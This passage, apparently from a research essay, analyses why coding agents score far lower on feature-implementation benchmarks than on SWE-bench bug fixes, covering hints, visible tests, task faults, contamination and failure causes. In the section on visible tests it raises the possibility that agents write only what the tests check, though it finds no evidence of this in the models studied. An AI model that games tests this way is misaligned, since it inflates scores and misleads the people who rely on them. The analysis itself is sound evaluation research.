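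Such a hint gives the agent much less information than a signature. The agent knows that something called `SheetWriter` has to exist, but not which file should contain it or what inputs it takes. If the agent's version takes a file name and the tests pass it an open file, the tests still fail. The rule can also miss a name. If `SheetWriter` had its own `to_csv` method, that name would already be in F and could never become a hint, although the agent might at least guess it from the existing code.

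### What do the hints do to the scores?

Doc2Feat-Bench can be run with or without the hints, but its builders have not published scores that compare the two. Scores rose sharply between the two versions of the paper, but that rise is not evidence that the hints help. DeepSeek-R1 in Agentless, for instance, went from solving 13 of the 114 verified tasks to 29, yet it has 107 usable patches in both versions, with the same split between single-file and multi-file tasks. The team probably graded the same patches again under a changed evaluation.

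Li and colleagues tested two levels of hints in FEA-Bench, but both give the agent the signatures. The fuller setting adds the docstrings and the developers' changes to non-Python files. When the models were also given the files that the reference patch edits, the fuller setting raised DeepSeek-R1's resolved rate from 8.4% to 9.9% and GPT-4o's from 5.6% to 6.1%. On an easier subset of 200 tasks, several models did better with signatures alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to the poor layout of the extra material in the prompt. Newer models working as agents may make better use of the docstrings.

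The best evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who changed what two agents were told on the 30 tasks of FeatureBench Lite. The table gives the share of tasks resolved, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| What the agent received | Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | GPT-5.1-Codex, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated prompt | 10.0% (3) | 16.7% (5) |
| Prompt revised by an engineer | 10.0% (3) | 20.0% (6) |
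| Prompt without interfaces | 3.3% (1) | 16.7% (5) |
| Prompt and the tests | 60.0% (18) | 63.3% (19) |

Zhou and colleagues measure the last two rows against 10.0% and 20.0%, the scores with the revised prompts.

Removing the interfaces removed the signatures and call paths from the prompt. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clearly defined interfaces are critical, but without them the two agents together solved only three fewer tasks, a difference that could easily arise from rerunning the test.

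The small loss is surprising, since a wrong name is supposed to make a solution fail. It was probably small because the agents could still find many of the names. Shayanfar and colleagues report that most FeatureBench tasks keep the signatures in the code as stubs. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues' engineer was instructed to confirm that the functions the tests target have lost their bodies but kept their signatures and docstrings. So in an L1 task, an agent without interfaces in its prompt could open the right file and read them there. An agent that knows a popular library well might also remember its function names. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to have the names in the prompt. Hiding them completely would probably lower scores much more.

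The naming problem can't explain FeatureBench's low scores, because agents get the names in the ordinary version of the benchmark and still fail most of the tasks.

### Are the prompts too vague?

FeatureBench's prompts could still lack other information, since a script and a language model write them. Zhou and colleagues had a senior engineer with five years' experience check the Lite set for such gaps. A task was acceptable if a competent engineer could complete it with only the prompt and the remaining code. When a task didn't meet this standard, the engineer rewrote its description, corrected import paths, or expanded docstrings that were too short or did not match what the code did.

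Gemini resolved three tasks both before and after the revision. GPT-5.1-Codex resolved five before and six after, and its passed rate rose from 53.9% to 60.2%. Zhou and colleagues take this to confirm that the automatic prompts are good enough.

That conclusion is reasonable for prompts that are obviously vague or wrong, but the instructions also told the engineer to delete any part of the solution that the script had left in the code. Deleting it should make the tasks harder, which could partly offset any gain from clearer prompts. The scores would also hardly change if few of the prompts needed work. In addition, a single engineer judged whether each task was solvable, and nobody had to solve one from the prompt, which would have been a stronger check.

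The revised prompts also affect comparisons between the Lite and full sets. These two agents' main Lite scores are identical to their scores with the revised prompts, so the published Lite set evidently includes the engineer's changes. Even with the original prompts, both agents scored higher on Lite than on the full set, so the changes aren't why Lite is easier, at least for these two agents.

### Why do visible tests help so much?

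Showing the agents the tests had a far larger effect than anything else Zhou and colleagues tried. Gemini resolved 15 more of the 30 tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 13 more. Gains this large are very unlikely to be chance, even with so few tasks. In the least favourable case, GPT-5.1-Codex would have failed all six tasks it had resolved before and resolved 19 others, and a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time if visible tests made no difference.

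Letting Gemini see the tests narrows the gap between its feature-implementation score and its SWE-bench Verified score of 74.2% from 64 points to 14. The comparison isn't fair, because the SWE-bench score comes from hidden tests and would presumably also rise if the agent could see them. Still, the result shows that Gemini can write many of these features when it can see the tests. The important question is which part of seeing them makes the difference.

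The tests may contain requirements missing from the prompt. For example, a docstring may say that a function rejects invalid input, while the exception it has to raise appears only in the test. If so, the low scores with hidden tests partly measure how well an agent guesses. The engineer's revision counts against this, because it aimed in part to add missing requirements and raised each agent's score by at most one task. However, a prompt can be clear enough for a competent engineer to build a sensible feature and still omit a detail that one of 60 tests checks.

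The tests may also help as feedback. The agent can run them, see what fails and keep working until everything passes. When the tests are hidden, the agent can still run its own code, but it has to decide for itself when the work is finished. On Lite, GPT-5.1-Codex passed 60% of the tests on average but resolved only 20% of the tasks, so it often had a partial solution that feedback might have helped it improve.

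Allowing the agent more steps helps much less. Zhou and colleagues varied the maximum number of steps for Gemini in OpenHands. It resolved two of the 30 tasks with 50 steps, two with 100, and three with 500, while its passed rate rose from 22.9% to 43.8% and then 45.1%. If feedback explains the gain from visible tests, the official tests must provide information that the agent's own checks do not.

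The agent may write only what the tests check. It could leave out options that no test uses, or return the right answer for the tested inputs and the wrong one elsewhere. FeatureBench seems to allow this to some extent. Shayanfar and colleagues found that Opus 4.6's successful patches on FeatureBench tend to be smaller than the reference patches even when the tests are hidden, and incomplete test coverage is one possible reason. This result isn't evidence that Gemini or GPT-5.1-Codex took shortcuts, and a task with dozens of tests is harder to game than one with a single test.

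All three explanations could be true at once, but they have different implications. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents need to get better at generating unit tests, which is right if the benefit comes from feedback. If the tests help by supplying missing requirements, better test-writing won't help much, because an agent can't write a test for a requirement it has never seen. And if agents write only what the tests check, the scores of 60.0% and 63.3% overstate how many features they built.

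An experiment to separate these explanations would give the same agents different parts of what the tests provide:

- For missing requirements, someone would write out in prose every behaviour that the tests check, including exceptions, default values and output formats. The agent would get this list and no tests. A large gain would mean that the ordinary prompts leave out too much.
- For feedback, the agent would get the ordinary prompt and could submit its code to a checker as often as it liked. The checker would report only how many tests passed. It couldn't show error messages, because these often contain the expected answer and would give away requirements.
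- For code that only satisfies the tests, the agent would see the original tests, and the researchers would grade it on new ones. These would cover the same documented behaviour with different inputs, along with any documented behaviour that the original tests skip.

The last comparison needs a control, because some solutions written without seeing the original tests would also fail the new ones. The researchers would have to take the solutions that passed the original tests in each condition and compare how often they fail the new ones. The ordinary runs on Lite produce only three to six such solutions per agent, which is too few, so the full set of 200 tasks would be a better choice.

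Even when they could see the tests, Gemini failed 12 of the 30 tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex failed 11. Missing requirements can't explain those failures unless the tests are faulty or depend on something the agents couldn't access. Some of these tasks were probably too large or too difficult for the agents.

### How often is the description at fault?

Deng and colleagues measured unclear requests more directly when they checked tasks for Doc2Feat-Bench's verified subset. They recruited five annotators with at least three years of Python experience and sampled up to 35 tasks from each project, 238 in all. Two annotators rated each task from 0 to 3 on how clearly the documentation described the feature and on how well the tests covered it, with higher ratings being worse. The researchers used the worse of the two ratings on each scale and removed any task with a 2 or 3 on either.

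This removed 106 tasks. Another 18 had serious problems, such as a pytest change whose documentation was full of unrelated edits. In total, 124 of the 238 tasks (52.1%) failed the check.

The ratings show that unclear descriptions and poor tests often go together. There were 82 tasks with a 2 or 3 for clarity and 82 with a 2 or 3 for their tests. Since at most 124 tasks can have had either fault, at least 40 must have had both. (The later version of the paper counts 77 rejections for unclear descriptions, presumably because it assigns each task a single reason.)

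In one example from the check, the documentation change for Birch, a scikit-learn algorithm that groups similar data points, omits the behaviour that the agent is supposed to implement. Even an agent that knows scikit-learn well can only guess what the tests require. A visible test would help it enormously by revealing the missing behaviour, rather than by helping it debug.

Faults like these seem to make a task almost impossible. Four models run in Agentless averaged 18.2% on the verified tasks and 10.7% on the full set. If half of the full set is faulty and the models do as well on the sound half as on the verified tasks, their average on the faulty half is 2 × 10.7 − 18.2, or about 3%. This is a rough estimate, partly because the verified subset has a larger share of single-file tasks.

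Judging by rejection rates, Doc2Feat-Bench's feature tasks were no worse than SWE-bench's issues before screening, so its rate isn't evidence that feature requests are unusually vague. OpenAI's annotators rejected 68.3% of SWE-bench, compared with 52.1% for Doc2Feat-Bench. The rates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had three annotators per task rather than two, and any one of them could get it removed. If each Doc2Feat-Bench annotator had the same chance q of rejecting any task, independently of the other, then 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.521, which makes q about 0.31, and three annotators would have rejected 1 − 0.69³, or about 67%. Real annotators tend to object to the same tasks, so a third would probably have added fewer rejections than that.

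The annotators were looking for somewhat different faults, though. OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject valid solutions, while Deng and colleagues asked whether the tests covered the documented feature, assuming their hints had already dealt with mismatched names. A task could therefore pass the second check and still be unfair to an agent without hints.

Both verified subsets exclude tasks that annotators found unclear, so vague descriptions are unlikely to account for most of the 32- to 45-point gaps between them. Some omissions remain, however. Deng and colleagues examined 160 failed attempts by eight models. In about 8% of them, the documentation did not specify how to handle invalid input, and the agent handled it differently from the developers.

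### Isn't filling the gaps part of the job?

Developers also work from incomplete requests, so one could object that an agent that needs everything spelled out lacks a skill the job requires. Deng and colleagues keep the unclear tasks in their full set for a similar reason. They point out that pull requests in real projects are often unclear at first, and that removing such tasks would make the benchmark less realistic.

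The objection is right about gaps that an agent can fill by reading the code. If every other function in a module raises a `ValueError` for invalid input, the new one should too, and an agent that does something else should fail. But nothing in the code determines whether a new function is called `drop_repeats` or `remove_duplicates`. A developer can pick any sensible name and then write tests that use it, while the agent has to match the name the developer picked.

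Developers can also ask for clarification. Deng and colleagues say that contributors and maintainers often clarify a pull request by discussing it. A benchmark agent gets the unclear request without the discussion. Shayanfar and colleagues cite experiments with deliberately vague versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the resolved rate depended both on the information supplied and on whether the agent could ask for clarification. A fair test of how agents handle incomplete requests would let them ask questions, or would accept any reasonable interpretation of what the request leaves open.

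How much to tell the agent depends on what the score is for. Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to match the hints to their own practice. If engineers normally design the interface before handing over the work, a benchmark with signatures is a good guide. If they hand over only a description of what users need, its scores will probably be too optimistic, because the agent doesn't have to find the right place in the code or design the interface.

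The gap compares feature requests with bug reports, so the objection has to be applied to both. In RealSWE, shorter, more realistic requests roughly halved the gap, so users may encounter a smaller gap than the one measured with carefully written issues.

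## How reliable are the SWE-bench scores on the other side of the comparison?

The headline gap is 74.4% minus 11.0%, so any error in the 74.4% SWE-bench score changes it. Contamination raises a SWE-bench score because a model trained on a fix may reproduce it. Weak tests also raise the score by accepting patches that don't resolve the issue. Both make the gap look wider than it is. Tests that reject correct patches lower the score and make the gap look narrower.

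### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that the company's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

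In 49 of these tasks, the tests require specific implementation details. One issue is a request for a diagram tool in the code checker pylint to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never mentions. Jimenez and colleagues' filter for import errors was supposed to remove such tasks, but it evidently missed at least this one.

In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three issues with the same function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The other seven tasks have various faults.

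The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. There may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit, though probably not many, since o3 solved those consistently. The audit was also unlikely to find weak tests, because it left out the tasks that o3 solved consistently, and a task whose tests accept wrong patches will tend to look like one of those.

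In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task in its repository and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%).

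Impossible tasks affect the comparison of bug fixes and features within Pro, where the gap disappeared, because they lower the scores of both types and shrink any difference between them. If 30% of each type were impossible, a 10-point gap among the solvable tasks would appear as 7 points. Impossible tasks could hide a large gap only if they were much more common among the bug fixes.

### Wrong patches that pass

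In the Sphinx example, the model's wrong patch failed only one hidden test. Without that test, the benchmark would have counted the patch as a success. The median SWE-bench task has only one fail-to-pass test, so there are often few tests that could catch a partial fix.

In OpenAI's review of Pro, the reviewing agents identified low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the fault in 4.1% of all Pro tasks. The engineers put the share at 9.4%. Agents may still write complete fixes for some of these tasks, so the scores are inflated by less than these shares. But the review may have undercounted such tasks, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts and may have missed tasks that agents pass easily.

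### Did the models remember the answers?

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the reference patch and the tests, and had 15 turns per task to elicit details it had not already revealed. All three models closely reproduced some patches or problem statements. Opus 4.5, whose score is the basis of the headline gap, reproduced a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, including the comment above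 it.

OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recall. Many of these bugs are also easy, so a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted might have been able to solve the bug without having seen the fix. The examples therefore show that some contamination exists, but not how much it raises a score.

The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic interest here, since contamination can make competitors look better than they are. That is a fair reason for caution, although OpenAI's evidence also counts against its own models.

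More recent scores are hard to explain without some outside knowledge. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Each must have solved at least 63 of the 82. The reviewers may have exaggerated how hard some of these tasks were, but the models are unlikely to have solved that many through good guesses.

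### Disguising the repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect on scores. They first tested recall without giving the models any code. Each model received a task's identifier and a small part of the issue. Human experts then revealed more of the issue round by round and checked whether the model produced details they had not yet revealed. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed signs of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

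The 18% is more convincing than the 65%, because the 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function. Someone who knows Django well could often do that from the issue alone.

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories while keeping the bugs and the behaviour of the code the same. They made four changes:

1. **Problem statement.** A language model reworded the issue, and a second model and a human engineer checked that the meaning was the same.
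2. **Names.** A program replaced the project's own names for files, functions and classes wherever the agent would see them. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` throughout. The program translated the agent's commands back before running them.
3. **Order.** Functions and classes in the files that the reference patch edits appeared in a different order.
4. **Local code.** An AI agent rewrote the code near the bug in a different form that behaved the same way.

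For the last two changes, Chen and colleagues ran the tests to confirm that the code still worked and the bug was still there. They used mini-SWE-agent and averaged the results over three differently disguised versions of each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved.

| Model | Original repository | Names changed | All four changes | Total drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
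| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | Not tested | 42.3 | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop is the largest, but it isn't comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage.

Changing the names had the largest effect. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points. With all four changes, the agents also worked longer, and more than 80% of the extra actions by the two models analysed went into exploring the repository. On one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same patch.

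These results fit two explanations. The models may have memorised the fixes, or they may be familiar with popular libraries and lose that advantage when the names change. Familiarity isn't really cheating, since a developer who has worked on Django for years has the same advantage, and it would also help with feature tasks in well-known libraries. The drops may therefore overstate how much the models gain from having seen the answers. They could also understate it, because a model may still recognise a disguised bug and reproduce the fix it memorised.

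Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues newer than the model, and it resolved 17.27% (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but only weakly. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. A similar reduction here would have been four or five tasks, which random variation could easily mask.

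### Recent issues as a control

Benchmarks can avoid memorised fixes by using new issues instead of disguising old ones. SWE-rebench continuously collects tasks from GitHub and runs every model five times in the same simple scaffold. If a model does much worse on issues that appeared after its release, contamination may have inflated its SWE-bench score.

The relevant score for Claude Opus 4.5, 43.8% on the January tasks, comes second-hand from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026). SWE-rebench (2026) gives no score for Opus 4.5 in its own notes on January, and its February leaderboard marks the model as not evaluated. The score is still plausible, because AI-Radar (2026) reports that the January set has 48 tasks, and 105 successes in 240 runs (five per task) would round to 43.8%. Wizwand's score for Kimi K2.5 also matches SWE-rebench's notes.

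A labelling error is still possible, because the two secondary pages attribute a neighbouring result differently. Wizwand lists 52.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while AI-Radar lists that score for Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and 51.7% for the model itself.

If the 43.8% is right, Opus scores about 31 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified. That is nearly half the headline gap, even without a switch to a feature benchmark. The simple scaffold is probably not the main reason. SWE-bench's own leaderboard also runs all models in one common scaffold, and Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% there with high reasoning, according to results reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison.

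The other three models in the FeatureBench comparison don't all show the same drop. The SWE-rebench months are in brackets, and the scores are percentages.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench | FeatureBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4 | 43.8 (January) | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 56.5 (December), 46.7 (January) | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.0 | 60.9 (February) | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55.4 or 69.6 | 44.7 (February) | 3.5 |

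DeepSeek scores as well on new issues as on SWE-bench Verified. Its Verified score of 60.0% may be too low, since the Vals AI breakdown by time to fix implies about 67%, but even from 67% its drop on new issues would be only about six points. When scores on new issues replace the Verified scores, the four models' gaps to FeatureBench range from 33 to 55 points.

Contamination is only one of several differences between the two sets of issues:

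- **Screening.** Annotators checked every task in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-rebench collects its tasks automatically and warns that some may be badly described or impossible to solve, so its scores may be lower for that reason alone.
- **Names and limits.** Until February, SWE-rebench did not tell agents which function names the tests call, and it stopped them after 80 steps. It then added names and signatures for some tasks and removed the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 47.1% in January to 60.0% in February, and Kimi K2.5 from 37.9% to 58.5%.
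- **Projects.** Willison counts 231 Django tasks and 75 SymPy tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-rebench's 57 February tasks come from 46 repositories. Many of these are probably less familiar to the models.
- **Tuning.** Developers often tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, as SWE-rebench points out. This can raise scores there even if the model remembers nothing.
- **Difficulty from month to month.** Gemini 3 Pro fell by almost 10 points between December and January, so January's tasks may have been unusually hard. With 48 tasks, a score of 43.8% is compatible with a long-run rate of anywhere from about 31% to 58%.

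SWE-rebench also reports no separate results for bug fixes and features, so part of the drop could come from feature requests.

The changes in February make the January score look like a poor guide to contamination. If Opus 4.5 had gained as much as Sonnet 4.5, it would have scored about 57% in February, and its drop from SWE-bench Verified would be 18 points instead of 31. This adjustment is rough because the tasks changed along with the rules.

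Chen and colleagues' results contain a similar comparison. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the new issues from SWE-rebench's March set. That drop of almost 30 points is also hard to attribute to memory alone. All 34 entries with scores on the February leaderboard reached at least 33.3%, so the March tasks may have been harder, or the set-up may have suited them badly.

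### Could memory also raise the feature scores?

If models remember parts of the removed code in FeatureBench, their feature scores are too high and the true gap is wider. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by comparing Opus 4.5's passed rate with the dates when developers first committed the tasks. The rate depended very little on the date. It rose and fell over time, but so did the amount of code required, and they conclude that a feature's size matters much more than its age. They think current models have probably had little exposure to these tasks.

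The comparison has no group of tasks that Opus 4.5 clearly hadn't seen. The tasks all date from May 2022 to September 2025, and SWE-rebench first listed the model in November 2025, so nearly all of the code could have been in the model's training data. A flat trend shows that code doesn't become easier the longer it has been public. That is some evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show how Opus would do on features it can't have seen.

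However, Opus resolves 11.0% of FeatureBench tasks, so memory can't be adding much to its score in absolute terms. Even if half of those successes came from memory, removing them would widen the gap by only 5.5 points.

### How much of the gap could these errors explain?

The evidence is enough to roughly correct Opus 4.5's score of 74.4%. Nobody has measured any of the three effects for Opus directly, so each row of the table uses a figure from other models or another benchmark.

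| Effect | Assumption | Change to the SWE-bench score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests reject correct patches | Opus solved between none and 31 of the 82 faulty tasks | +7 to +15 |
| Contamination | Opus would lose 8 to 24% of its successes in disguised repositories, like the three models tested on all 500 tasks | −6 to −18 |
| Weak tests accept wrong patches | Between none and 9.4% of all tasks are false successes | 0 to −9 |

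The first row excludes the faulty tasks. Opus resolved 372 of the 500 tasks. If none of those 372 were faulty, it resolved 372 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89.0%. If 31 were faulty, as with GPT-5.2, it resolved 341 of 418, or 81.6%.

Combining the assumptions that lower the SWE-bench score most gives about 54%, and combining those that raise it most gives about 83%. The gap to FeatureBench would then be between 43 and 72 points, compared with the reported 63. Errors in the SWE-bench score could therefore account for up to 20 points of the reported gap, about a third of it, or the true gap could be up to 9 points larger than reported. The 54% figure is probably too low, because faulty tasks that Opus solved from memory may be counted against it twice.

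This correction covers only the SWE-bench side. Unclear descriptions or overly strict tests in FeatureBench would make the 11.0% score too low and the gap look wider than it is.

The new issues suggest a similar upper limit for Opus if the 18-point estimate for February is about right, and a limit of 31 points if we take the January score as it stands. But the 31 points also include the effects of unscreened tasks, missing names and the step limit, so they shouldn't all be attributed to errors in SWE-bench. Even at 43.8%, Opus would resolve new issues four times as often as FeatureBench tasks.

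## What goes wrong when agents fail at features?

Errors in the SWE-bench scores explain at most about a third of Opus 4.5's headline gap, so most of the gap must come from what happens on the feature tasks. The evidence from a failed attempt consists of the tests' error messages and the trajectory, a record of everything the agent did.

### What do the error messages show?

Zhou and colleagues sorted Opus 4.5's failures on the full FeatureBench by Python error type. NameError was the most common, TypeError and AttributeError were also frequent, and AssertionError was the most common of the rest. The last column of the table gives alternatives to their explanations.

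| Error | When it occurs | Zhou and colleagues' explanation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| NameError | The code uses a name that it has not defined or imported | The model edited one file and lost track of references to others | The agent forgot to write a helper in the same file |
| TypeError | A call has the wrong number of inputs, or a value is of the wrong type | The model guessed an interface instead of reading the file that defines it | A faulty function of the agent's own returned the wrong kind of value |
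| AttributeError | The code asks an object for something it does not have | The same guessing | The agent's new class lacks a method that the tests call |
| AssertionError | The code runs, but a test finds the wrong result | The prompt gave the model enough information to write a complete program | The prompt left out a requirement, or the agent's logic is wrong |

The explanation for NameError is plausible, but the way FeatureBench builds its tasks may add to the number of these errors. The script that removes a feature also removes imports, so an agent that rewrites a function correctly but doesn't restore an import it needs will cause a NameError.

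These errors are also easy to find. Python reports an undefined name as soon as it runs the line, so Opus probably never ran many of the faulty lines. If so, it failed to check its work as much as it failed to reason across files. Telling the agent to test more may not be enough. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, cites an experiment in which adding or removing instructions about testing changed results by at most 2.6 percentage points, and suggests that the checks built into a scaffold may matter more.

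Zhou and colleagues attribute the TypeErrors and AttributeErrors to "laziness", but an error message can't show whether the agent opened the relevant file. The agent may have read the file a hundred steps earlier and still used the wrong name. Only the trajectory shows which happened. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes TraceProbe, a tool that converts the records of different agents into a common format so that researchers can compare how they searched, edited, tested and recovered from mistakes.

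The conclusion about AssertionError is the weakest of the four. Code that reaches the test's assertion probably has the right names and inputs, but it can still return the wrong default value because nobody told the agent the right one.

Error counts have two further problems. If they count tests, a single missing import can add dozens of NameErrors in one task. An error also stops the test, which hides any later faults. *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attempt to add distributed tracing to mlflow, which involves passing records called spans through several modules. The model wrote many of the required functions and passed 56.7% of the tests, but it left out an import between two modules, used the wrong condition to decide how to handle each span, and did not finish the code that converts spans for export. In a test that needed all three parts, the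 missing import could produce a NameError that hid the wrong condition until someone fixed the import.

### Three causes in Doc2Feat-Bench

Jiang and colleagues examined 160 failed attempts on Doc2Feat-Bench and identified three main difficulties: editing several files, understanding existing modules, and interpreting the documentation.

The evidence for the first is that scores are much lower on tasks whose reference patch changes more than one file. The mlflow attempt is an example of how such a task can fail. But multi-file tasks usually also need more code, and finding the right files is only part of the problem. With Agentless, Claude 4 Sonnet's edits matched the reference patch's files in 66 of the 114 verified tasks, but it resolved 32, so in at least 34 tasks it edited the right files and still failed.

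The earlier version of Jiang and colleagues' paper gives an example of the second problem from pylint, where the task was to add a "no-header" option that hides module names in the output. The developers wrote a new class for this, but DeepSeek-v3 changed the methods of an existing one. Its patch passed every fail-to-pass test but broke many pass-to-pass tests.

At least in Agentless, most failed patches don't break existing tests. Claude failed 82 of the verified tasks there, and its patches broke existing tests in at most 23 of them. The other 59 or more failed only because the new feature didn't work as the tests required. These failures could still involve a misunderstanding of the existing code, since a new function may call an old one incorrectly without breaking it.

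The third difficulty is hard to separate from missing information. In the scikit-learn Birch task that annotators rejected, the documentation says only that the setting `n_clusters` can now be `None`, but the developers meant that the algorithm should then skip its final grouping step. The verified tasks still have smaller omissions, so an agent that guesses wrong there hasn't necessarily misread the documentation.

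### Attempts that never produced a usable patch

The earlier version of the paper listed faulty tool calls, rather than documentation, as the third cause. These differ from the other causes because they may stop the agent before it writes the feature. The table shows how many of the 114 verified tasks ended with a patch that the evaluation could apply to the code, and how many were resolved.

| Model | Agentless: usable | Agentless: resolved | OpenHands: usable | OpenHands: resolved | Success rate of usable OpenHands patches |
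|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 114 | 32 | 105 | 43 | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 112 | 30 | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 114 | 32 | 78 | 29 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 112 | 24 | 75 | 13 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 107 | 29 | 54 | 8 | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 114 | 15 | 74 | 9 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 114 | 15 | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 114 | 14 | 62 | 0 | 0% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the unusable patches to OpenHands keeping a running history of the agent's exchanges with the repository. On tasks involving several files, this history often exceeds the model's context window, and the run ends with an empty or incomplete patch. Agentless limits how much code it retrieves and checks that the patch is complete.

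In OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder resolved 14 more tasks than Claude. If Claude had also produced 105 usable patches and 37% of them had succeeded, it would have resolved 39 tasks instead of 29, so unusable patches would account for about 10 of the 14 tasks. The true figure is probably lower, because the runs that overflowed were probably on harder tasks. In Agentless, where all of Claude's patches were usable, only 28% succeeded.

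Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of zero in OpenHands is mostly due to failed tool calls. On one Astropy task, it sensibly tried to list the repository's contents, but it sent the command as plain text instead of the JSON format OpenHands required. The call failed, and Gemini repeated it until the history was full. Gemini resolved 14 tasks in Agentless, so its OpenHands score is almost no evidence of how well it can write features. None of its 62 usable patches matched the files in the reference patch, which shows that a patch can count as usable because it applies cleanly, without being a serious attempt at the task.

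Gemini 3 Pro had a milder form of this problem on FeatureBench. In one case it called the file-reading tool with an input named `path` instead of `file_path`. Zhou and colleagues infer that the model is weak at large-scale code editing, but a wrongly named input doesn't show that. The error can't have made most runs fail, since Gemini resolved 18 of the 30 Lite tasks once it could see the tests.

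It is hard to say whether faults like these belong to the model or the scaffold. A developer choosing a product would count them, because the product fails either way. They are mostly noise in judging whether models are worse at features than at fixes, unless long feature tasks cause more of them, as the overflowing histories suggest.

Unusable patches also affect another feature benchmark, *RACE-Bench* (2026), which has 528 feature additions:

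| Agent | Usable patches | Tasks resolved | Success rate of usable patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 506 | 370 (70.1%) | 73% |
| TraeAgent | 417 | 278 (52.7%) | 67% |
| AutoCodeRover | 508 | 152 (28.8%) | 30% |

TraeAgent is 17 points behind mini-SWE-agent overall but only about six points behind on usable patches. AutoCodeRover almost always produces a usable patch and still does worst, so its problem is the content of its patches.

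### What changes when the model stays the same?

Agents may fail partly because they run out of steps. On FeatureBench Lite, Qwen3-Coder's passed rate rose from 28.9% with a limit of 50 steps to 30.4% with 100 and 38.3% with 500. It resolved one task at each of the lower limits and two at the highest, so the extra steps mostly produced partial progress. Gemini 3 Pro, the other model tested, gained little from having more than 100 steps. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this holds in general, but Qwen3-Coder's results contradict that.

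Changing the scaffold can affect how much text a model reads more than how well it scores. On FeatureBench, Gemini 3 Pro used 6.2 million input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) per task in OpenHands and 2.5 million in Gemini CLI, but its scores were almost the same.

Wang and colleagues designed CodeSpec specifically for features that run through several parts of a repository. It works in four stages:

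1. The model splits the request into smaller requirements and lists the functions or classes that each one involves.
2. It links these into a chain from the feature's entry point to the visible result. For every link, it has to cite a reason from the request and supporting evidence from the repository, such as an existing pattern of calls.
3. It turns each chain into two sets of executable checks. Architecture checks test whether the parts exist, connect properly and pass data along. Behaviour checks test outputs, boundary cases and changes of state.
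4. The agent writes the code, runs the checks and corrects what fails, until everything passes or it reaches the limit on interactions.

The table compares five scaffolds on all 200 FeatureBench tasks, each running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. RTADev also plans the design first, but in prose.

| Scaffold | Passed rate | Tasks resolved | Cost per task | Cost per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 37.1% | 18 | $0.11 | $1.22 |
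| Claude Code | 41.1% | 23 | $0.10 | $0.87 |
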